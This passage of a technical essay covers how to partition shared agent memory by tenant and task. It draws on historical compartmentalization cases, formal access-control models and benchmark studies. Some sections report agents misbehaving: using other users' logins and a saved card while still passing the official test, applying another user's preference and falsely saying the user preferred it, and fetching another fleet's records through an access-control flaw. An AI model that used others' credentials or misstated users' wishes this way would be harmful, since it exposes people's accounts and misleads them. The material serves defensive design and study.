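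Feynman also describes young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. He got permission to tell them that they were working on a bomb, and says that they then solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, broadly confirms the change, reporting that the team went from completing less than one simulation a month to completing 12 between April and July 1945.

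It is less clear how much of this came from lifting the secrecy. Archer attributes a major part of it to running up to three problems at once on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Feynman says the soldiers began inventing better methods once they understood the work, so explaining its purpose may have led to some of the technical improvements. But the team had also recently changed leaders, and the war gave everyone a reason to hurry.

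Los Alamos also provides an argument for compartments. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and open discussion inside the lab helped him as well as his colleagues. Stricter compartments would probably have reduced what he could pass on, though his work on the bomb required him to know a good deal about it.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. In Feynman's account, senior staff there knew that they were separating uranium but didn't know how the bomb worked, and the people under them didn't know what they were making. The plant staff kept getting a measurement of the uranium wrong even though Los Alamos sent instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go to Oak Ridge himself. The Army objected that information from Los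 Alamos should stay in one place, but eventually let him go.

As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked if they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they did. He asked whether it might explode, which had not occurred to them.

Army officers had considered the danger. They knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium 235 and that the plant would never hold that much, so they thought it was safe. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and that slow neutrons are much more effective at this. In solution, less than a tenth as much uranium could start a reaction. The officers' fact was correct but lacked the condition that limited it, like a copy of Alder's lesson without the part about the schema.

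Oppenheimer asked two groups to calculate how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, which were close enough to increase the danger.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, why the boxes had to stand apart and how cadmium could make a solution safer by absorbing neutrons, all of which was elementary at Los Alamos. The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own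 calculations and began redesigning the plant.

Other accounts support the outline. *Searching for a response* (2019), a scholarly article about Feynman's wartime work, says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent nuclear accidents. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* mentions his safety work there. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, which draws on a local newspaper and a biography, places the visit in 1944 at the Y-12 plant. It says the plant kept enriched solution in drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons, arranged in potentially unsafe ways in several buildings. None of these sources independently confirms the conversation with the colonel.

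Feynman also says that the plant would have blown up, which is probably too strong. In a later accident at an Oak Ridge laboratory, uranium solution spilled into a tank of water and started a chain reaction, but it damaged nothing and caused no measurable radiation exposure, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. However, such a reaction kills people through radiation, as Feynman explains, and workers standing beside a drum in 1944 would not have had the laboratory's thick concrete walls to protect them.

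The case is a strong argument against withholding warnings, but a weaker one against compartments in general. Oak Ridge needed only a few facts about neutrons, not everything Los Alamos knew. Neither side could see this alone, because Los Alamos didn't know how Oak Ridge handled the solution and Oak Ridge didn't know there was anything to ask. Someone had to look at both sides before better instructions could help. In a divided lesson store, a reviewer who can see failures in one partition and lessons in another could find such gaps, as Segrè did.

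### Wider access after 2001 and the leak of 2010

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that American agencies had failed to share what they knew. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had a US visa, and in March that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on its watchlist until August 2001. An FBI analyst then misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations, applied them more strictly than they were written, and kept a criminal investigator out of the search for al-Mihdhar.

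The Commission criticized the need-to-know principle for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also pointed out that officials risked punishment for disclosing too much and had little to gain from sharing. It didn't claim that sharing would certainly have prevented the attacks.

Over the next few years, US policy moved towards wider access. By 2007 the intelligence agencies had a policy memorandum called "Responsibility to Provide", which appears in the *Electronic Reading Room* of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008) directed them to make their reports as useful as possible to readers. In August 2010, an order from the White House (2010) set up a programme to protect classified information that the federal government shares with states, local authorities,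 tribes and companies. That October, President Obama signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records.

WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables the following month. The State Department had shared many of its cables on a military network so that other agencies could use them. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and passed them to WikiLeaks. Manning had the necessary clearance. Few of these cables, which came from embassies around the world, could have been relevant to an analyst in Baghdad, but the system didn't require users to show a need for each one.

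The State Department then cut the military network's access to its cable database. In October 2011, Executive Order 13587 required agencies to set up programmes for detecting insider threats and created a committee to oversee both the sharing and safeguarding of classified information.

These two episodes do not measure which policy does more harm. Both are famous because something went wrong, and the plots that shared information helped to stop and the leaks that compartments prevented are much harder to count. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the order that still sets out the general system of classification, says that the nation's progress depends on the free flow of information and that its defence requires some information to remain confidential. It does not offer a way to weigh these needs against each other.

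The most important facts that the CIA failed to pass on concerned only two men, though, while Manning copied a quarter of a million documents. An agent that retrieves four or five lessons per task has no ordinary reason to read thousands. An operator could therefore record every retrieval and limit how many lessons each agent can retrieve in an hour, while still letting agents search widely. This would make it harder to copy the whole store, but it would do little to stop a single bad or confidential lesson from causing harm, since one retrieval can be enough.

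### Letting the content cross without the source

The 9/11 Commission suggested another way to reduce the conflict. Agencies would separate information from its sources when they first write a report, so that the information could be shared more widely. Intelligence agencies already had a format for this, called the tear line. Originally, a line across the page marked the part of a report that a reader could tear off and pass on to people without access to the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* connects the current policy to the intelligence reform law that Congress passed in 2004.

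That policy is Intelligence Community Directive 209, which ODNI published as *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. It took effect in September 2012, after the leak and the new controls, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists it. A tear line gives the substance of a more restricted report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. Its facts and judgements must agree with those in the original report.

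Alder's lesson could have a tear line as well:

The lesson for Alder only is to generate code before compiling, with a note that Alder's script fetches its schemas from the server cedar-7. Its source is listed as the repair of a failed build in Alder's repository. The version for wider release is to run the generator script first if the compiler reports a missing module and the repository holds a schema with the same name. Its source is listed as one successful repair by an agent, with a note that nobody has tested the lesson elsewhere.

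The second part leaves out the customer and the server but keeps the condition under which the lesson applies. It also states how much evidence there is, because a reader who can't see the source has no other way to judge the lesson. Similarly, the directive requires tear lines for unevaluated reports of domestic threats to describe the source as "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for that judgement, and as "undetermined" if it lacks enough information. These labels concern the source, and even a credible source can be wrong about a particular claim.

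Most of the directive deals with getting tear lines written. A report that contains threat information and restricts further distribution must normally include one from the start, so readers don't have to know the information exists before they can ask for it. For other reports, readers can request a tear line and suggest its wording, but the agency that produced the report has to approve the text. The agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal. These rules partly correct the incentive the Commission criticised, because refusing to share now also takes some effort.

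An agency must also tell the recipients of a tear line if its assessment of the source's credibility changes. For lessons, this means the operator has to keep a private record linking each released version to the original and to the agents that received it. If Alder later discovers that the build passed for an unrelated reason, the operator can correct the released version too.

Removing the source can also make repeated lessons look like independent confirmation, a problem the directive doesn't solve. Suppose a Birch agent follows the released lesson and stores its own version, and the operator releases that one too. Readers now see two lessons from two unnamed customers and may not realize that both go back to Alder's build. An operator could assign each original source a meaningless code and keep it on every later version, so that readers could count the sources without learning who they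 are.

### Three formal rules

Computer scientists have turned parts of need-to-know into rules that a machine can enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model in the 1970s for military computers whose users had different clearances. Each user, program and document has a level, such as public, confidential or secret. A program may not read anything above its own level or write anything below it, so secrets do not flow down. With Alder's lessons as the confidential level and a common pool as the public one, this gives:

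- Allowed: an agent working at Alder's confidential level reads a lesson from the public pool.
- Refused: the same agent writes a lesson to the public pool.

The refusal applies even if the lesson contains nothing confidential. Bell and LaPadula didn't want security to depend on a program's good behaviour, since a program might contain hidden code that copies secrets to where others can read them. The precaution suits agents, which may follow instructions planted in a document. But it also blocks the three useful sentences of Alder's build lesson, unless the operator exempts a trusted program and makes it responsible for releasing them.

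Levels alone can't express need-to-know, because Alder and Birch both have confidential lessons. The model therefore adds categories. An agent may read a lesson with level L and a set of categories C only if the agent's level is at least L and its categories include everything in C. An agent labelled (confidential, {Alder}) can read a lesson with the same label but not one labelled (confidential, {Alder, payroll}).

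Kenneth Biba proposed the opposite rule a few years later for a different purpose. His levels describe how far people can trust information, and less trusted material may not flow up into more trusted material. In the strict version, a program may not read anything less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted. For an agent that writes draft lessons, and a store of lessons that engineers have approved:

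- Allowed: the agent reads a lesson from the approved store.
- Refused: the agent writes its draft lesson into the approved store.

Under the strict version, a highly trusted agent couldn't read a web page or a customer's error message either, which would make it useless for most work. Biba also described a milder version in which a program may read less trusted material, but its level then drops to match. An agent that reads a public forum could still write lessons for the rest of that session, but only as untrusted drafts. The level never rises while the program runs, so the operator would need to keep sessions short and start each one fresh.

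David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall model in 1989, based on the rules for consultants who advise competing companies. At first a consultant may read any client's files. After reading one bank's files, the consultant may not read those of a competing bank, but may still read an oil company's. If Alder and Birch compete, the same rule for an agent gives:

- Allowed: an agent that has read Alder's lessons reads those of a hospital that doesn't compete with Alder.
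- Refused: the same agent reads Birch's lessons.

Confidential information could still get around the wall through a third company. Suppose one agent reads Alder's lessons and copies part of them into the hospital's store. A second agent, which works for the hospital and Birch, reads the copy. Neither agent has read from two competitors' stores, but Alder's information has reached an agent that works for Birch. Brewer and Nash therefore also forbid an agent to write to one company's files if it can read another company's confidential data. They exempt sanitised data, which no longer reveals the company it came from. A tear line is meant to produce roughly this kind of data.

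### Why each lesson needs two labels

Secrecy rules and trust rules can require a lesson to move in opposite directions. Suppose an operator has a shared pool for lessons that are tested and safe to publish. The two kinds of rule would treat possible additions as follows.

| Lesson | Does the secrecy rule allow it into the pool? | Does the trust rule allow it into the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's tested build lesson, with the server name | No | Yes |
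| An untested compiler tip from a public forum | Yes | No |
| An untested note about Alder's private files | No | No |
| A tested lesson about a public compiler | Yes | Yes |

If an operator uses a single label for both confidentiality and trust, so that the most confidential lessons also count as the most trusted, agents at different levels can't share lessons. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule, an agent at level a may read a lesson at level l only if a ≥ l, while Biba's strict rule requires l ≥ a. Both conditions hold only when l = a, so each level becomes an isolated store.

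If secrecy and trust have separate labels, the operator can share the last lesson in the table everywhere and see what each of the others lacks. Removing the server name from Alder's lesson makes it less confidential but no more reliable, and testing the forum tip improves only its reliability. Rewriting a lesson to remove confidential details can also introduce mistakes, so a version rewritten by a model should count as untested until someone has checked it.

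Oak Ridge needed an exception of this kind. A trust rule would have allowed the information about neutrons because it came from the people who understood it best, but a secrecy rule would have blocked it. The colonel had to decide that safety mattered more than secrecy.

Whoever makes such exceptions has to see material from both sides, which makes that person's files a target. After the war, Feynman's colleague Frederic de Hoffmann decided which Los Alamos documents the government could release. To avoid frequent trips to the guarded vault that held the originals, he kept copies of all of them in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened one by guessing that the combination was the first six digits of the mathematical constant e, and the same combination opened the other eight. A program that prepares lessons for release to other partitions does much the same job as de Hoffmann,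 and it would be safer if it read one partition at a time and kept no copies.

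## Dividing the store by tenant

Operators usually set the boundary between tenants first. A badly placed boundary between tasks makes agents less effective, but a leak between tenants can break a contract or a law, and the operator can't undo the leak once another customer has read the information.

### Why operators separate tenants first

Confidential details are hard to keep out of lessons because they are often part of what makes a lesson useful. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group and learns which methods and settings suit one scientist's crystallography experiments. The agent writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and in doing so reveals the first scientist's unpublished work.

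Telling the agent to be discreet isn't a reliable safeguard. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers train most models on conversations with one user at a time, so the models don't learn to track who may know what. The paper cites tests in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions about privacy.

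*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark in which several users' agents work together, measured the benefit and the risk of sharing in the same experiment. Agents given a memory with a private and a shared part completed 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of their tasks, depending on how strongly their instructions stressed privacy. But the rate at which they broke the rules about who may see what also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

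A contract may also forbid an operator from using one customer's data for another's benefit, even if nothing confidential leaks. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which tested shared memory with invented users and facts, notes that a real service would need a user's consent before sharing that user's experience. Users would also need a way to inspect and delete what agents had learned from them. The paper found little leakage in its tests but warns that this does not justify using shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

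#### Deletion

Separate stores save a lot of work when a customer leaves or a person asks to have their data erased. If Alder has its own partition, the operator can delete that partition and its backups. In a pooled store, the operator has to find every lesson that drew on Alder's data, and may lose other customers' lessons as well.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes LinEra, a system that records which source texts a model could see when it wrote each memory. Deleting a source makes every memory derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, because most summaries had at least one deleted turn among their sources. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model had worked from four turns at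 a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

Merged lessons have the same weakness. Suppose 5% of customers leave each year and an operator has merged the experience of ten customers into one lesson. The chance that at least one of the ten leaves within a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If that happens, the operator has to delete the lesson or rewrite it from the remaining sources.

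Deleting part of a user's memory can also leave clues to what was deleted. For example, a deleted preference for diving in warm tropical water might be inferred from other things the user told the agent. *MemLeak* (2026) examined agents that store both text and images, and found that 18.3% of deleted facts could be worked out from the remaining texts and 12.0% from the remaining images. Deleting a tenant's whole partition avoids this as long as no copies exist elsewhere.

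### Sharing procedures and keeping preferences private

Preferences are another reason to separate tenants, as the hospital reviewer's way of counting procedures showed. But an operator could still share the lessons that don't depend on preferences.

ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, gives each user's agent two private collections, one for preferences and one for lessons from that user's own tasks. A common pool holds lessons from all users. Before a lesson enters the pool, a model replaces the contributor's details with placeholders and notes which preferences a later agent should look up. For example, a lesson about ordering drinks might include an instruction to check the user's preferred temperature, but it should not include anyone's actual choice.

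For each new task, the agent receives up to five lessons, chosen together from its user's own collection and the pool. It also receives up to ten of its user's preferences and can search for more while it works. The software determines whose preferences the agent can search, so preferences are hard-partitioned. The protection for lessons is weaker because it depends on the model removing every detail it should.

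The researchers tested ShareMem with four models on three benchmarks. On Mind2Web, agents choose the next action on recorded pages from real websites, and the score is the percentage of steps they get right. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks from 56 users who want deliveries, in-store purchases or travel bookings. On this benchmark, the lesson stores start empty and grow as the agents succeed. MemoryCode tests whether agents write code that follows the conventions a user set in earlier sessions. The table shows how many points higher agents scored with ShareMem than with only their own user's preferences and lessons.

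| Model | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +4.10 | +2.16 | +2.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +3.79 | +2.46 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +2.46 | +1.34 | +1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.35 | +1.25 | +0.94 |

Sharing helped in all 12 cases, though only slightly in some. But it made agents using Gemini less consistent on VitaBench, where the share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts fell by 0.13 points.

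Private memory helped far more than shared lessons. On VitaBench, Qwen succeeded on 7.0% of tasks without memory and 26.9% with its user's preferences. Adding the user's own lessons left the rate at 26.9%, and adding shared lessons raised it to 29.1%. On MemoryCode, preferences alone raised Qwen's score from 2.6 to 59.8 out of 100. Both benchmarks test whether agents respect preferences, so large gains from preferences are expected. Even so, Qwen scored 3.21 points higher on MemoryCode when it received all of its user's coding preferences at once, without any shared lessons, than with ShareMem. A tenant may therefore gain more from better use of its own data than from other tenants' lessons.

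### When other users' lessons help

The setup of the Mind2Web test favoured sharing. The researchers divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that, for each website, one user had all the practice tasks and a different user had all the test tasks. Users therefore had no experience of their own with the websites they were tested on and could get it only from the shared pool.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers divided the same tasks among the users in other ways, with Qwen as the model. When users had no lessons of their own from the websites in their test tasks, sharing added 4.10 points. When they had such lessons for 49.6% of the tasks, sharing added 1.30 points, about a third as much, and at 98.8% it lowered the score by 0.13 points. This fits the pooling threshold calculated earlier, above which a tenant does better with its own record.

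#### Lessons from agents' own runs

Most of the Mind2Web lessons came from people demonstrating the tasks correctly. A deployed service would learn mainly from its agents' own runs, which contain mistakes. The researchers therefore replaced the 1,009 human demonstrations with recordings of agents attempting the same tasks. The score fell by 5.90 points with ShareMem and by 1.53 with local lessons only.

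This doesn't show that local stores are more robust to poor lessons. In this setup, local lessons always came from other websites, while shared ones usually came from the website in the task. The researchers point out that a lesson's quality matters more when the lesson is relevant.

The result is still discouraging for sharing, because almost none of its advantage remained. ShareMem scored 40.7% and local memory 40.4%, compared with 46.6% and 41.9% when all the lessons came from human demonstrations. However, the recordings included both correct and wrong actions by agents. On VitaBench, where agents stored lessons only from tasks they had fully completed, sharing still added 1.25 to 2.46 points. Sharing what agents learn by themselves can probably work if the operator has a good way to tell which runs succeeded.

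### Preferences and passwords that reach the wrong user

The researchers also tried sharing the preferences themselves. Agents saw up to ten preferences, normally with at least seven from the current user. Each preference from another user was labeled with its owner, and agents were instructed not to copy it. All four models had lower average scores with this method than with ShareMem on both VitaBench and MemoryCode. Gemma scored 50.1 on MemoryCode, compared with 56.9 when it saw only the current user's preferences.

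To see how often agents ignored the labels, the researchers examined tasks that failed after the agent had seen other users' preferences. The agent had clearly applied one of those preferences in 3.45% of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 3.38% of 4,904 on MemoryCode. Gemma had the highest rate, 10.69% on MemoryCode. In one case the user's record listed extra ice for milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot, as another user had once done, and claimed that the current user preferred it that way. The true rates may be higher, because the model that checked the failures counted a case only if it reached the same verdict three times.

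#### Other people's logins

Using the wrong entry is more serious when the entry is a password. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from the 99 simulated users of AppWorld into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that agents needed, the top five search results included someone else's login. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% with other ways of writing and searching the notes, and only dividing the store by user removed the problem.

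In ordinary searches, agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. But when the memory had no login for the current user and exactly one other login, worded as the user's own, each of seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. Adding the user's own login next to the wrong one reduced wrong-account use from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

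Naming the owner within each note also worked well, reducing misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. It had a small drawback, since each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was accurate. If the note named the wrong owner, most of the misuse returned. For these reasons, So and colleagues recommend using owner names as a second layer of protection behind access control, and taking the name from the authenticated session.

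An operator who only checks whether tasks succeed could miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official test while using somebody else's account. One agent used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for.

### How tenant boundaries fail

Search over a pooled store is the simplest way for one tenant's lessons to reach another, and it caused the leaks between synthetic users described earlier. Mudgal and colleagues reported those leaks in a study named MemLeak, which is separate from the MemLeak study on deletion. Separate stores, owner filters and ownership checks on the search results each blocked the leaks, but checking ownership after the search can leave an agent with very few results. When ShareMem ran without places reserved for the current user, on average fewer than two of the ten preferences its search returned belonged to that user,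 and an ownership check would have removed the rest.

#### A record fetched by its identifier

Agents can also reach lessons by means other than search. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in live use. Some of them work for the company that makes it.

MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into fleets. An agent with trust level 1 should be able to read only its own fleet's records, while one with level 2 may also read those of other fleets. But when the researchers gave a level-1 agent the identifier of another fleet's record, the agent requested the record and the service returned it. The code for such requests checked only that the agent belonged to the right tenant and ignored the agent's identity, which the service had already established. An agent could therefore read another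 fleet's record if it had the identifier, which it might come across in a message from another fleet.

The company fixed this the next day. In a second test, the service refused all 36 requests that level-1 agents made for other fleets' records and allowed all 36 from level-2 agents. Its refusals look the same as its reply for a record that doesn't exist, so an agent can't use them to find out which records exist.

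Agents also found other fleets' secrets in 72 of 164 searches for them, even with a filter for their own fleet. In a separate experiment, none of 80 similar searches found any. The second test covered only requests by identifier.

Margalit and colleagues also report that the boundary between tenants held, but they ran all of their tests inside a single tenant. Their only evidence for the boundary is the service's design, which they describe. They expect the service to reject any request from another tenant and leave confirming this to future work.

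*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, describes a similar flaw that let people change records. Someone signed in to manage one agent's memories could approve, reject, delete or merge another agent's if they knew or guessed the identifiers. The software now checks which agent a memory belongs to before making any of these changes. But everyone who uses the interface still shares one access key, so the fix doesn't separate one operator from another.

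An operator can test for these flaws by signing in as Birch and trying every operation on one of Alder's records, including searching, fetching, editing, merging and exporting. Every attempt should fail, including those made through a support tool or an old version of the interface.

### Tenants that compete

A shared lesson can harm the tenant that contributed it even if it contains nothing confidential. Say Alder and Birch are retailers that buy from the same supplier. After 40 failed attempts, Alder's agent discovers that the supplier's ordering system gives a discount on orders sent in a particular format. The lesson doesn't mention Alder and would work for anyone. If the operator shares it, Birch gets the same discount the next day without the failures.

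The earlier cost formula counts this as a benefit because it adds up failures across all tenants. Alder would not see it as a benefit, and might withdraw from the pool or switch off memory. Based on the pooling calculations, large tenants also probably gain little from contributing. A competitor could also read from the pool without contributing, or deliberately add misleading lessons.

Under the Chinese Wall rule, an agent that had read Alder's lessons could not read Birch's. But the operator would have to know which tenants compete, and a company planning to enter a new market may not want to reveal its plans. It is probably easier to decide whether to share a lesson based on its subject. A lesson about a public compiler rarely gives a company an advantage over its rivals, but one about a supplier or a research method might. The operator could also let the contributor keep a valuable lesson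 private for a year before sharing it.

### Permissions for individual lessons

Tenants might accept some sharing if they could control it more precisely. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that current software for groups of agents either shares all memory or gives each agent a private store. It suggests role-based permissions, so that a project manager's agent could read summaries from a developer's agent without seeing the code.

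*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system. The system records permissions as links between users, agents and resources such as databases. For example, a contractor at Alder might be linked to the build agent, which is linked to the code repository but not to the payroll database. The system has a private memory for each user and a shared memory. One set of rules governs what enters the shared memory and how the system rewrites it first, and another governs what each user can read.

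The permissions can change and don't have to be mutual. Alder could let a partner company read its lessons about deliveries without getting access to the partner's lessons in return. If the partnership ended, the operator could revoke the permission without moving or deleting any lessons. Dividing the store by tenant alone doesn't allow this, because it treats every company outside Alder the same way.

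However, finer permissions create more opportunities for mistakes. With 400 tenants, there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 possible permissions for one tenant to read from another, so the operator would have to manage them in groups. A person or program also has to classify each lesson. *AIM* (2026) enforces permissions in the search index but uses a model to classify entries as private or shareable. If the model marks Alder's server name as shareable, the index will show it to everyone who can read shared entries.

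*GateMem* (2026) tested several ways to manage memory for groups of users. Its 91 long interactions contain 2,218 hidden checks of whether the agent is useful, withholds what a user is not allowed to see and forgets what it should delete. It found a consistent tension between the three aims. The survey on memory security cites another test, HEAMS, in which a policy that reduced leaks also made agents share less of the information people were allowed to have.

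### Small and new tenants

Small tenants lose the most when each tenant has its own store. Suppose an error occurs once in every 1,000 tasks, and an agent has to fail five times before it learns to avoid it. A tenant with 10,000 tasks a week reaches five failures within four days. A tenant with 100 tasks a week needs almost a year, and by then the software that causes the error may have changed.

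The Mind2Web users who gained the most from sharing had no experience of the test websites, and a new tenant is in the same position. But a new tenant also has few preferences and logins of its own, and agents misused other people's logins most often when the user's own was missing. A shared pool for new tenants should therefore contain procedures and leave out anything that belongs to a particular user.

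This pool could be small. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested a system that keeps at most ten lessons from successes and ten from failures, and gives the agent all of them for every task. With GPT-5.5, accuracy across four simulated users rose from 68.1% to 73.2%. In case studies, the researchers moved one user's lessons to another user with a different mix of tasks, and the system continued to adapt them.

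An operator could give every new tenant a starter set like this. Tenants could read it but not change it, and would not have to contribute anything. A person could check 20 lessons for customers' details before releasing them, which would be impractical for a pool of thousands. But a set this small would mostly cover common problems, so small tenants would still have to learn about the rare ones by themselves.

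## Dividing the store by task

Separating the lessons of Alder's build-repair agents from those of its code reviewers mainly guards against negative transfer, in which experience from one setting makes an agent worse in another. For example, a build-repair agent may learn that it can stop as soon as the build passes. A reviewer that follows the same lesson may approve a change that compiles but does the wrong thing. The separation does little for confidentiality, because both kinds of agent work for the same customer.

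An operator can tolerate more mistakes at this boundary than at the one between tenants. A reviewer that retrieves an irrelevant build lesson can ignore it, and if it doesn't, the operator can hide the lesson from reviewers the next day. A hard boundary, by contrast, would make the agents on each task learn separately how to run Alder's tests.

Some tasks need a hard partition for confidentiality, just as tenants do. For example, payroll agents may store lessons about salaries that code reviewers must not see. Otherwise, whether to partition depends on how often lessons from other tasks help and how often they hurt.

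### Lessons from other coding benchmarks

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Transfer Learning* by giving coding agents lessons only from other kinds of coding work. Their six benchmarks cover short programming exercises, bugs in large projects, command-line work, the replication of scientific results and machine-learning research. The agent, GPT-5-mini, first attempted tasks from all six, and the same model judged each attempt and turned it into a memory. When the agent was then tested on one benchmark, it could retrieve three memories, all from the other five.

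The researchers compared four formats, from the most concrete to the most abstract:

- A raw record contains the agent's commands and their output, without its reasoning.
- A workflow states a goal and gives a short sequence of reusable commands.
- A summary describes the task and the attempt, and explains why it succeeded or failed.
- An insight gives general advice under a title and a short description, and leaves out specific files and other details.

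The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | No memory | Raw records | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming exercises) | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real projects) | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
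| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 31.5 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| ReplicationBench (scientific replication) | 11.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 18.9 |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Average | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

All four formats raised the average score, and the more abstract ones raised it more. Raw records lowered the score on two benchmarks, while insights didn't lower it on any.

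Some of these changes look larger as percentages than they are. Every MLGym-Bench score is a multiple of one-twelfth, so the benchmark probably had 12 tasks. The 8.3-point gain with insights would then be a single task, as would the loss with raw records. The reported averages are consistent with a total of 491 tasks, of which the agent solved 257 without memory, 262 with raw records and 275 with insights. If these counts are right, raw records led the agent to solve one fewer task on MLGym-Bench and four fewer on Terminal-Bench 2, but ten more on the other benchmarks. Seven of the 18 additional tasks that the agent solved with insights came from ReplicationBench.

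The gain also depends on counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The success rate of a single attempt rose only from 43.5% to 45.4%. Insights also raised the three-attempt average for two other models, by 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 points for Qwen3-Coder. The benefit is therefore probably real, though small.

#### Other tasks' lessons or more lessons?

Kim and colleagues also claim that lessons from other benchmarks work better than lessons from the same one. On three of the benchmarks, the agent averaged 58.4% without memory and 60.1% with ReasoningBank, which stored lessons only from the benchmark being tested. It averaged 63.0% with insights from the other benchmarks. If lessons from other benchmarks were better, an operator would have little reason to divide a store by task.

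But ReasoningBank had only 97 lessons, while the pool from other benchmarks had 431. The larger pool could have scored higher just because it was more likely to contain something useful. When the researchers tested a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the pool, the average score rose with the number of lessons. A third system, AgentKB, had 5,899 memories, many from general reasoning tasks, and averaged 61.3%, so size alone doesn't determine the score. A fair comparison would need stores of the same size and format, one from the same benchmark and one from others.

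The average also generally rose as the researchers added sources. They report the best result with nine source domains but describe only six benchmarks, so it is unclear what the additional domains were. Dividing a store by task reduces both the number of lessons and the variety of sources each agent can search. Because the test pool always excluded the agent's own benchmark, these results don't measure how much an agent would gain from lessons from both its own benchmark and others.

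#### What the agents reused

To find out why the lessons helped, the researchers collected tasks that the agent had failed without memory but solved with insights, and had GPT-5 classify how each memory helped. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes, following the required output format and writing a quick test when no official one was available.

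One such habit came from a LiveCodeBench problem. The lesson was to check a fix with a few small tests written directly at the command line. An agent retrieved this lesson while repairing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, followed it and solved the task. Without memory, the agent had made a simpler change in a different file and failed.

Habits like these are worth sharing between Alder's build repair and code review. In the earlier cost formula, they belong to G, the lessons every partition needs, so they raise the cost of a hard division by task. But because they are general and fairly few, an operator could share them and keep the rest of the store divided.

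### Why abstract lessons travel better

Insights differ from raw records in more than level of detail, so Kim and colleagues also compared insights with each other. They asked a model to guess the original task from the insight alone. A close guess meant that the insight still contained a lot about its source. The 30% of insights whose tasks were guessed least accurately gave an average success rate of 53.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for the 30% whose tasks were guessed most accurately. The less specific insights did better on each benchmark, but by only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

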